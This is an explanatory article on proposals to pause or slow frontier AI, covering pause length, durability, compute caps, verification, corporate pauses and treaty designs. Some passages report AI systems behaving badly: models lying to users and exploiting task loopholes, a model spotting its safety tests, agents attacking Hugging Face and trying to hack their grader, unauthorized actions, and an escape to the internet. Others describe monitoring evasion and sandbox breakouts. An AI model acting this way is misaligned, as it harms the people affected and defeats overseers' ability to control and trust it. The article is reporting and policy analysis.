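# Pause length and pause durability in proposals to slow AI

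## What length and durability mean in an AI pause

An AI pause is a period in which developers stop the training and research that would make frontier AI, the most advanced systems at the time, more capable. Models already in use keep running. A slowdown is any measure that delays advances in frontier capability, and a pause is the strictest kind. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed slowdowns lasting from a couple of months to several decades.

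Anyone who wants a pause has to weigh its length against the odds that it lasts. Suppose the choice is between a one-year pause that every major developer will obey in full and a ten-year agreement that may break down in its second year. The ten-year agreement may still gain less time than the one-year pause, and it may end in a worse way.

The parties also have to agree on what the pause forbids. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several options: freeze each company at its present level, let the laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, ban models above some level of dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips one developer may hold.

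### Training, and why chips are the usual handle

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to the text or images a user gives it. Computers set these weights through training, adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of hardware. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer a question, needs far less hardware per task. Most pause proposals stop frontier training but permit inference. Rodriguez (2026) explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could therefore keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do now.

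A model's training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it, usually counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Proposals to slow AI usually restrict compute because it depends on physical objects that are expensive, specialized and hard to make. A new training method can be emailed across a border, but a hundred thousand chips have to be physically shipped, and they leave sales records and tax filings.

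Very few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips if they acted together. This concentration may not last, and *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as an asset that governments should preserve, chiefly by restricting exports of chip-making equipment.

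Limiting compute is an imperfect way to limit capability, though. Rodriguez compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Lennart Finke writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a treaty's cap on training compute does not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well. Both kinds of limit need verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping to an agreement, but inspectors can check only what they have access to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out training in an undeclared data center.

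### Alignment and the use of extra time

Most people who ask for a pause want time for alignment, which an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), defines as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Alignment is difficult partly because of how models are trained. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and their co-authors at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute stress in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that nobody can edit a model's weights to give it a particular goal. Developers can only reward the behavior they want and then examine the result. Scher and his co-authors cite models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts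 to prevent it.

Evaluating a trained model is also becoming harder. Rodriguez recounts that safety testers found Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behavior in those tests proved little. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe.

More time might help because alignment research and capability research normally advance together. By the time researchers understand one model, developers have replaced it with a stronger one. During a pause, alignment research can continue while the systems it must deal with stay the same, or nearly so. People disagree deeply about how much of this time alignment needs. The useful quantity is the required extra time, which is the calendar time alignment needs beyond what it would have had without the pause.

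The value of a year-long pause may depend on when it happens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that current models give them plenty to study. Governments could also use a pause to set up regulators and auditors, and the public could use it to decide what it wants from AI.

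### Announced length, time in force and effective delay

The length of a pause can mean three different things, and they can differ greatly. The announced length is how long the parties intend the pause to last when they agree to it. The time in force is how long it actually lasts. The effective delay is how much later dangerous capability arrives because of the pause. Any progress developers make during the pause or regain afterward reduces this delay.

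Take an invented case. Two governments announce a ten-year pause, and after two years one of them resumes training. While the pause was in force, a quarter of normal progress continued through secret work, exempt research and countries outside the agreement. This share is the leakage, and over 24 months it amounts to six months of ordinary progress. Chips also piled up unused, as did untried methods and money. Such a stock is an overhang, and it allows faster progress once training restarts. Say that this catch-up surge wins back another six months. Then:

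effective delay = time in force × (1 − leakage) − time regained afterwards

= 24 × (1 − 0.25) − 6 = 12 months

So the pause was announced for 120 months, stayed in force for 24, and delayed dangerous capability by 12. The delay is the figure to compare with the required extra time. If alignment needed 18 more months, this pause did not provide enough time, even though it was in force for 24 months.

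Recent forecasts for real measures also show gaps between announced length and effective delay. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also looked at a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using any improved model for AI research. He projected that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay can be longer than the wait because the wait recurs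 with each new model. These are medians of very wide distributions from one group's forecasting model, so they are better evidence that announced length and effective delay differ than of the exact amounts.

### How a pause erodes

The durability of a pause is how likely it is to stay in force and be obeyed up to a given date. Any statement of durability needs a date, because a pause can be almost certain to last through its first month but very unlikely to reach its tenth year. The hazard of collapse is the yearly rate at which a pause still in force breaks down, and it can change over time.

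A pause can end through open defection, when a party announces that it is leaving or openly starts training again. Treaties often let a party leave lawfully. Finke surveyed arms and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that they mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave, rather than when the treaty as a whole has served its purpose.

Secret work means staying in the agreement while training models or improving methods where others cannot see. A breakout is an attempt, hidden or open, to advance before the others can respond. The response window is the time they have to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), this window can shrink even while everyone complies, because the world's stock of compute keeps growing.

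A political reversal ends a pause without any cheating, when the governments that agreed to it, or their successors, decide it is no longer worthwhile and lift it. Three Berkeley professors who support a ten-year halt, and helped design one, concede in their Mint commentary, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that policymakers in the United States and China may lack the patience for it.

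Even without any of these, a pause can lose its effect if too few countries join. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere.

### What people have asked for since 2023

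The first demand to reach a wide public was an open letter published on March 22, 2023, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them.

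No such pause followed. The letter did add urgency to government work on AI, according to a Wikipedia article preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but the companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. The six-month figure also had few defenders among people worried about AI. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing, and the organizers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Many people had signed the letter to show support for some other, usually stronger, measure. Most also thought the companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If they were right, a six-month pause would have caused almost no delay.

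The length in question has moved a good deal since the letter:

- March 2023: at least six months, in the open letter.
- Also in 2023: no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an essay in TIME that the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, describes as advocating a global shutdown. The campaign group PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht that May, asks for an international pause until developers can prove safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause AI*.
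- 2025: "potentially decades", in the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors. In September of that year the Future of Life Institute had published a statement, now with some 134,000 signatures, for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.
- September 2026: "an extra year or two", in Amodei's essay.
- October 2026: about ten years, in a working paper by more than two dozen researchers who would replace chips capable of training with chips that can only run existing models.
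- November 2026: 60 to 90 days, the waiting period that Amodei proposed in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted 14 days, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

Some demands specify no length. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, so that it could be slowed later.

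The figures in the list measure different things. Six months and ten years are announced lengths. The 2025 proposals set a condition for ending the halt, and "decades" is a guess at how long meeting it could take. Amodei's year or two is an effective delay, the time gained before models reach critical levels of capability, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training. A one-year pause that everybody obeyed could therefore still miss his target if leakage and a catch-up surge reduced the delay by a few months. His 60 to 90 days apply separately to each significantly more capable model, and only to its use in building later ones.

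## The case for a short, enforced slowdown

The 2023 debate that Ben West hosted brought out an argument for a short pause at a later date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the idea a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought*. The leading developers would continue until their models were close to dangerous. They would then stop for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, and use the time to work on alignment.

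Timing matters because a developer can use its lead only once. If the leading company is twelve months ahead of a rival that refuses to pause, it can stop for up to twelve months before the rival catches up. If it uses all twelve while models are still too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from them, it will have no lead left when the models become worth studying. Waiting is also risky, because developers have to recognize the right moment before it passes.

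### Amodei's two essays

Amodei applies much the same reasoning to 2026 and compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei also thinks the danger has come much closer. He writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced drastically faster because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Then in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

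Amodei's September plan begins with a step that Anthropic committed to alone. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding because it was unfavorable. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

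The rest of the plan would require companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which the US government would have to grant an antitrust waiver. Democracies would also negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae reports that Amodei compares this limit to the SALT agreements, which restricted American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and considers it at the very edge of what is possible. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

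Amodei's "extra year or two" seems hard to gain without China. According to WPXI, he told readers in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown that used up the whole American lead would therefore gain a year at most, unless China slowed down too or export controls lengthened the lead.

In the November essay, Amodei explains why he does not ask for more. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can draw its competitors toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", although he concedes that being ahead speeds up the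 whole field.

Only one of these reasons, the worry about authoritarian states, concerns feasibility, and it counts mainly against a pause that leaves China out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes he would not. If that is right, Amodei's objection to a long halt rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can make it safe. According to thezvi, Amodei's essay never explains why he is confident.

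### What a waiting period buys

Amodei's outline for US legislation has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

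This is a much smaller demand than a halt. The company could keep selling its models and continue its research, using older models as tools. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts work on alignment, security and safety, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post. People trying to make a new model safe can therefore use it two weeks before people trying to build a stronger one. That head start has some value even if the slowdown hardly delays dangerous AI.

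Lifland also estimated the gain from the 14-day version. The table lists that estimate beside his figures for the longer wait and for Anthropic's pretraining delay.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same milestones |
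| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because the company can keep improving its methods, data and existing models between November and January, while the run waits. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei admits in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues, but he expects it to make up only part of the lost time. In Lifland's model it makes up more than nine-tenths. They may be measuring different things, since Amodei is talking about Anthropic's schedule and Lifland about when dangerous capability arrives.

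A waiting period makes researchers work with an older model, and the time they lose depends on how much the new one would have helped. In a hypothetical 90-day wait, if the new model would speed up research by 10 percent, the company accomplishes with the old one what the new one would have done in about 82 days, so it loses eight days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days, and it loses another 45 with every later model that brings the same gain. The rule therefore slows research very little while AI contributes little to it, but a great deal once AI does most of the research.

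Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that advanced in small steps might avoid much of the wait. The 14-day figures likewise assume that the company keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Even with these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days gains less than half of the one year at the low end of Amodei's range. Lifland welcomes the rule but wants a longer wait, because he thinks alignment needs many years.

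### Stronger rules within one country

The AI Futures Project had already proposed tougher domestic measures in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could start requiring companies to slow down almost at once. They call their proposals tentative, the product of the better part of a week's work, and list four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules are ready that let training resume.
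- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Those figures would leave 5 percent for everything else.
- A cap on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors to enforce it.

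The group would start with the simplest option and move toward the harder ones, choosing either the compute shares or the cap on research models.

Under the rule on compute shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Auditors would then not be asked to tell safety research from capability research, which they would struggle to do. A company has little reason to disguise capability work as safety work if its competitors can read it, and outsiders could spot flagrant cheating.

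A nine-month wait is three to four and a half times as long as the two to three months Amodei suggests. Lifland and colleagues point out that the longer wait would also delay when a model becomes able to sabotage research or secretly align its successor to itself.

They consider the risk ceiling the best system in principle, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them advance when they had strong evidence of safety. But their example ceiling of 1 percent a month is less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed at that level for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11 percent. The assessments would also be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. By December Lifland was arguing for caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, instead of Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without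 adequate safeguards.

A common worry about any domestic rule is that China will catch up. The August post argues that Chinese companies would also slow down somewhat. They train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods and weights, so weaker American models would give them less to work with. The post still calls for domestic rules to grow into an international agreement as early as possible, and does not consider a short American slowdown sufficient.

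### The pauses of 2026

Several companies' partial pauses in 2026 offer a test of the claim that developers can meet a limited demand and outsiders can check it.

OpenAI announced the first of these on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller ones, according to the post as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It restarted the large run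 on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. In July, OpenAI described a smaller step it had taken earlier. It had suspended internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught.

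Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the pause applied only to higher-risk training environments.

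OpenAI paused again in September, and more broadly, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company suspended training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that training and internal use resumed on October 1.

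OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days. The public learned this on October 23, three weeks after training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Their review came from a pilot earlier in the year, so it cannot confirm the September repairs either.

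Unlike the earlier pauses, Anthropic's pretraining delay was not prompted by an incident. The company moved the start of the run from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related work, according to UA.News, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes the models' weights harder to steal.

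Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin. The delay was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 stock-market prospectus that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough and what counts as safety research rather than capability research under the 14-day rule.

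Embedded evaluators could in principle check both the dates and the use of new models. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can evidently learn a good deal about a company's pace if it gives them access. But according to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet granted the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

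Companies that pause alone also cannot be sure that their rivals are doing the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they make such decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Amodei proposes putting the rules into law, which he considers the only way to get every company to follow them.

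## The case for a long international halt

Supporters of a long halt think alignment needs far more time than a short slowdown can gain. If it needs twenty more years, a slowdown that gains two years would leave eighteen years of work undone when dangerous systems arrive. Since nobody knows how long alignment will take, most of them would end the halt when a condition is met rather than on a set date, and would try to build an agreement that can last until then.

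Scher and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They want governments to prepare for a long halt because experts disagree widely about how difficult alignment is, and a failure with superintelligence would be irreversible. They do not claim to know that alignment will take decades, and governments could end the halt early if it proves easier than feared. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but say it "also might not be enough". They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

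One objection to a long halt is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need good reason to believe that the systems were aligned, or that they could get useful work from unaligned ones. These problems give governments a reason not to rely on AI for this research, though they do not show that the approach would fail. Scher and colleagues allow that it might work if developers became far more cautious.

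Proponents of a long international halt reject the surgical pause, in which developers keep working until a critical moment and then stop. They argue that if developers misjudge that moment and stop too late, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. A small council could change the rules quickly, and other powerful states could join it later.

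If the United States halted alone for many years, it would lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be only 13 to 14 months behind even if they could not closely follow American companies. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead, but this applies to a slowdown in which American companies keep advancing.

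The agreement would limit training runs according to the amount of compute they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the coalition would prohibit the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the higher limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model.

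Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. The draft would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take around two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore be much better at preventing large secret training runs than medium-sized ones.

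Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Tracking only new chips would be easier, and they will soon outnumber existing ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If owners registered their existing chips voluntarily, the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

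Inspectors would then check that the chips ran existing models and did not train new ones. One promising method is to measure power consumption, which rises and falls in a regular rhythm during training because many chips repeat a cycle of calculations together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator hides training among declared inference. Over a long run, the test detected most disguised training within a day. Of the disguises tried, only varying the amount of real work in each cycle weakened the test. Like other checks on declared chips, the method cannot reveal a secret data center.

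*The Closing Window* says that if governments don't trust such tests, they could demand full details of what the chips were running, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would give up the economic benefits of inference and make a long halt much more expensive.

### Why the agreement would weaken

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient had governments adopted it in late 2025, though they saw no political will for it then. They also say that further progress in AI could make it less effective. The compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is below the level at which monitoring begins.

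Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, which is roughly what two years of ordinary progress would achieve. Another such invention could undermine the agreement with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need much less compute from the start.

The draft therefore restricts research that would lead toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. It allows narrower work, such as research on self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would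 suggest that someone had done banned research.

AI systems can do some of this research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that inspectors would have to check that capable models were not working on restricted topics. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. This problem has become more pressing since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They wanted to halt before AI could automate its own development, but Amodei's account of 2026 suggests that this has begun. A halt starting now would probably need the controls on inference that they had hoped to avoid.

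### What would happen to violators

Monitoring can reveal secret training but cannot stop a government that openly leaves the agreement. Members would respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the violator's AI development. They would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that never joined.

Members would have to respond quickly to a defection because the agreement leaves existing chips in place. A country with enough of them could begin a large training run soon after deciding to defect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using current AI, and relies on monitoring and the will to enforce the rules to compensate for the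 shorter time to respond.

The halt would have no fixed end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project, and could add conditions about unemployment or the balance of power. Each extra condition would probably lengthen the halt and give governments something else to dispute when deciding whether to end it.

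Scher and colleagues hope the agreement would last as long as necessary but admit that this "may not be practical". They think leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause, proposed in October 2026, would make it harder to resume training by having factories replace chips that can train frontier models with inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and a co-author of the plan, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training requires certain operations which the new chips would restrict. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards. Even in large numbers, the new chips would be of little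 practical use to a human or an AI system trying to train a new frontier model.

Some inference-only chips would have an approved model's design and weights built into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but they are not very attractive to buyers because new models soon replace the old ones. A pause would remove that drawback. The pause might also gain some commercial support over time, since companies that had bought these chips would lose money if better models made them obsolete.

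As production of the new chips increased, governments would phase out the old ones. Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to find them and keep them from training models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests slowing the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only produce text. Cables between racks of chips carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and inspectors could replace them with connections that carry 100 megabytes a second, 4,000 times slower. That might leave enough capacity to produce text while making large-scale training very slow.

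William Fithian, another co-author, says that the tools for monitoring existing chips will probably take some time to become reliable. This makes the first years risky, because the number of chips capable of training AI would be highest while inspectors were still developing their methods. Fithian is somewhat reassured by the scale on which a violator would have to cheat, and says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That makes a secret Chinese program easier to rule out, but also gives Beijing more reason to worry about cheating by American companies.

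### What a ten-year pause would require

The plan's ten-year figure is an estimate of how long governments could enforce the pause, not of how long alignment would take. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their Mint commentary, expect that the pause could last a decade or more if governments implement it properly. Between them, the commentary and the Nautilus interview give several conditions:

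- The United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so.
- Governments complete a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing training-capable chips.
- Inspectors strictly monitor chip factories.
- Training methods improve slowly enough that a violator still needs a very large number of chips.
- Leaders in both countries remain patient enough to keep cooperating.

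The condition about training methods may be the hardest to control. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that summarizes *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that a pause is enforceable as long as a prohibited training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold could be higher if violators actively conceal their clusters, since they might manage to hide larger ones.

Suppose a dangerous new model would need the equivalent of a million H100s today. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, the requirement would fall to 10,000 in a little over four years. To keep the requirement above that level, and the pause enforceable, for ten years, annual gains would have to slow to about 1.6-fold. Efficiency might well improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers could not test ideas on frontier models. But in this example the chip rules would not last a decade unless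 something also slowed research.

The hardwired pause has an advantage over the 2025 draft once the old chips are gone, because a government that wanted to resume training would first have to produce suitable hardware, giving the other parties more time to respond. They would probably have less than the decade that Scher and colleagues mention, because factories would still be making advanced chips and could perhaps switch back to the older designs. The quality of factory inspections would therefore matter more with each year of the pause.

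Eichengreen and colleagues also expect self-interest to help keep the agreement in force. A government that defects might gain an immediate advantage, but it could lose more later if the agreement collapses and its rivals resume training too. This argument works only if the first government to defect cannot gain a decisive lead before the others catch up.

Mint allows for a few internationally governed research sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared projects. These sites would allow supervised research but could add to leakage. Mint also warns that existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them, since no new company could train a competing model.

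### Open-ended pauses and permanent bans

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* rejects a six-month pause and asks for one of "indeterminate length". The group wants development to resume only once there is broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. Elsewhere on the same page, it says the pause should last until developers can build "provably safe AI". These conditions could be met many years apart, because experts might agree that a method is safe long before anyone can prove it.

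During a fixed pause of, say, three years, less careful companies could catch up with the leaders and then start racing when it ended. PauseAI argues that this would not matter under an open-ended pause, if no company could resume until it knew how to build AI safely. The group also takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that fear of AI might make its development taboo and permanently deprive people of its benefits. It hopes that clear conditions for resuming would prevent this, but a strict demand for proof of safety might have the same effect as a taboo.

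PauseAI would ban general models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It would also ban any general model that developers expected to exceed GPT-4. Its compute limit is ten times that of the 2025 draft, but the GPT-4 rule would cover many smaller models. Regulators could approve exceptions for training runs they considered safe, so that alignment researchers could still learn from larger models.

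An international treaty would keep the pause in force. Governments would track chip sales and impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules, and might use military force in extreme cases. PauseAI also wants to restrict improvements in hardware and algorithms, partly to limit overhang, but accepts that algorithms would be harder to police. The group admits that a political compromise could be worse than no pause, for instance if one country paused alone or nobody properly enforced an international agreement.

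The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence also makes public support a condition for ending its ban. This gives voters a say even if most experts already consider the technology safe. The statement can help build the political support that a long ban needs, but it does not set a compute limit or explain how governments would detect and punish violations.

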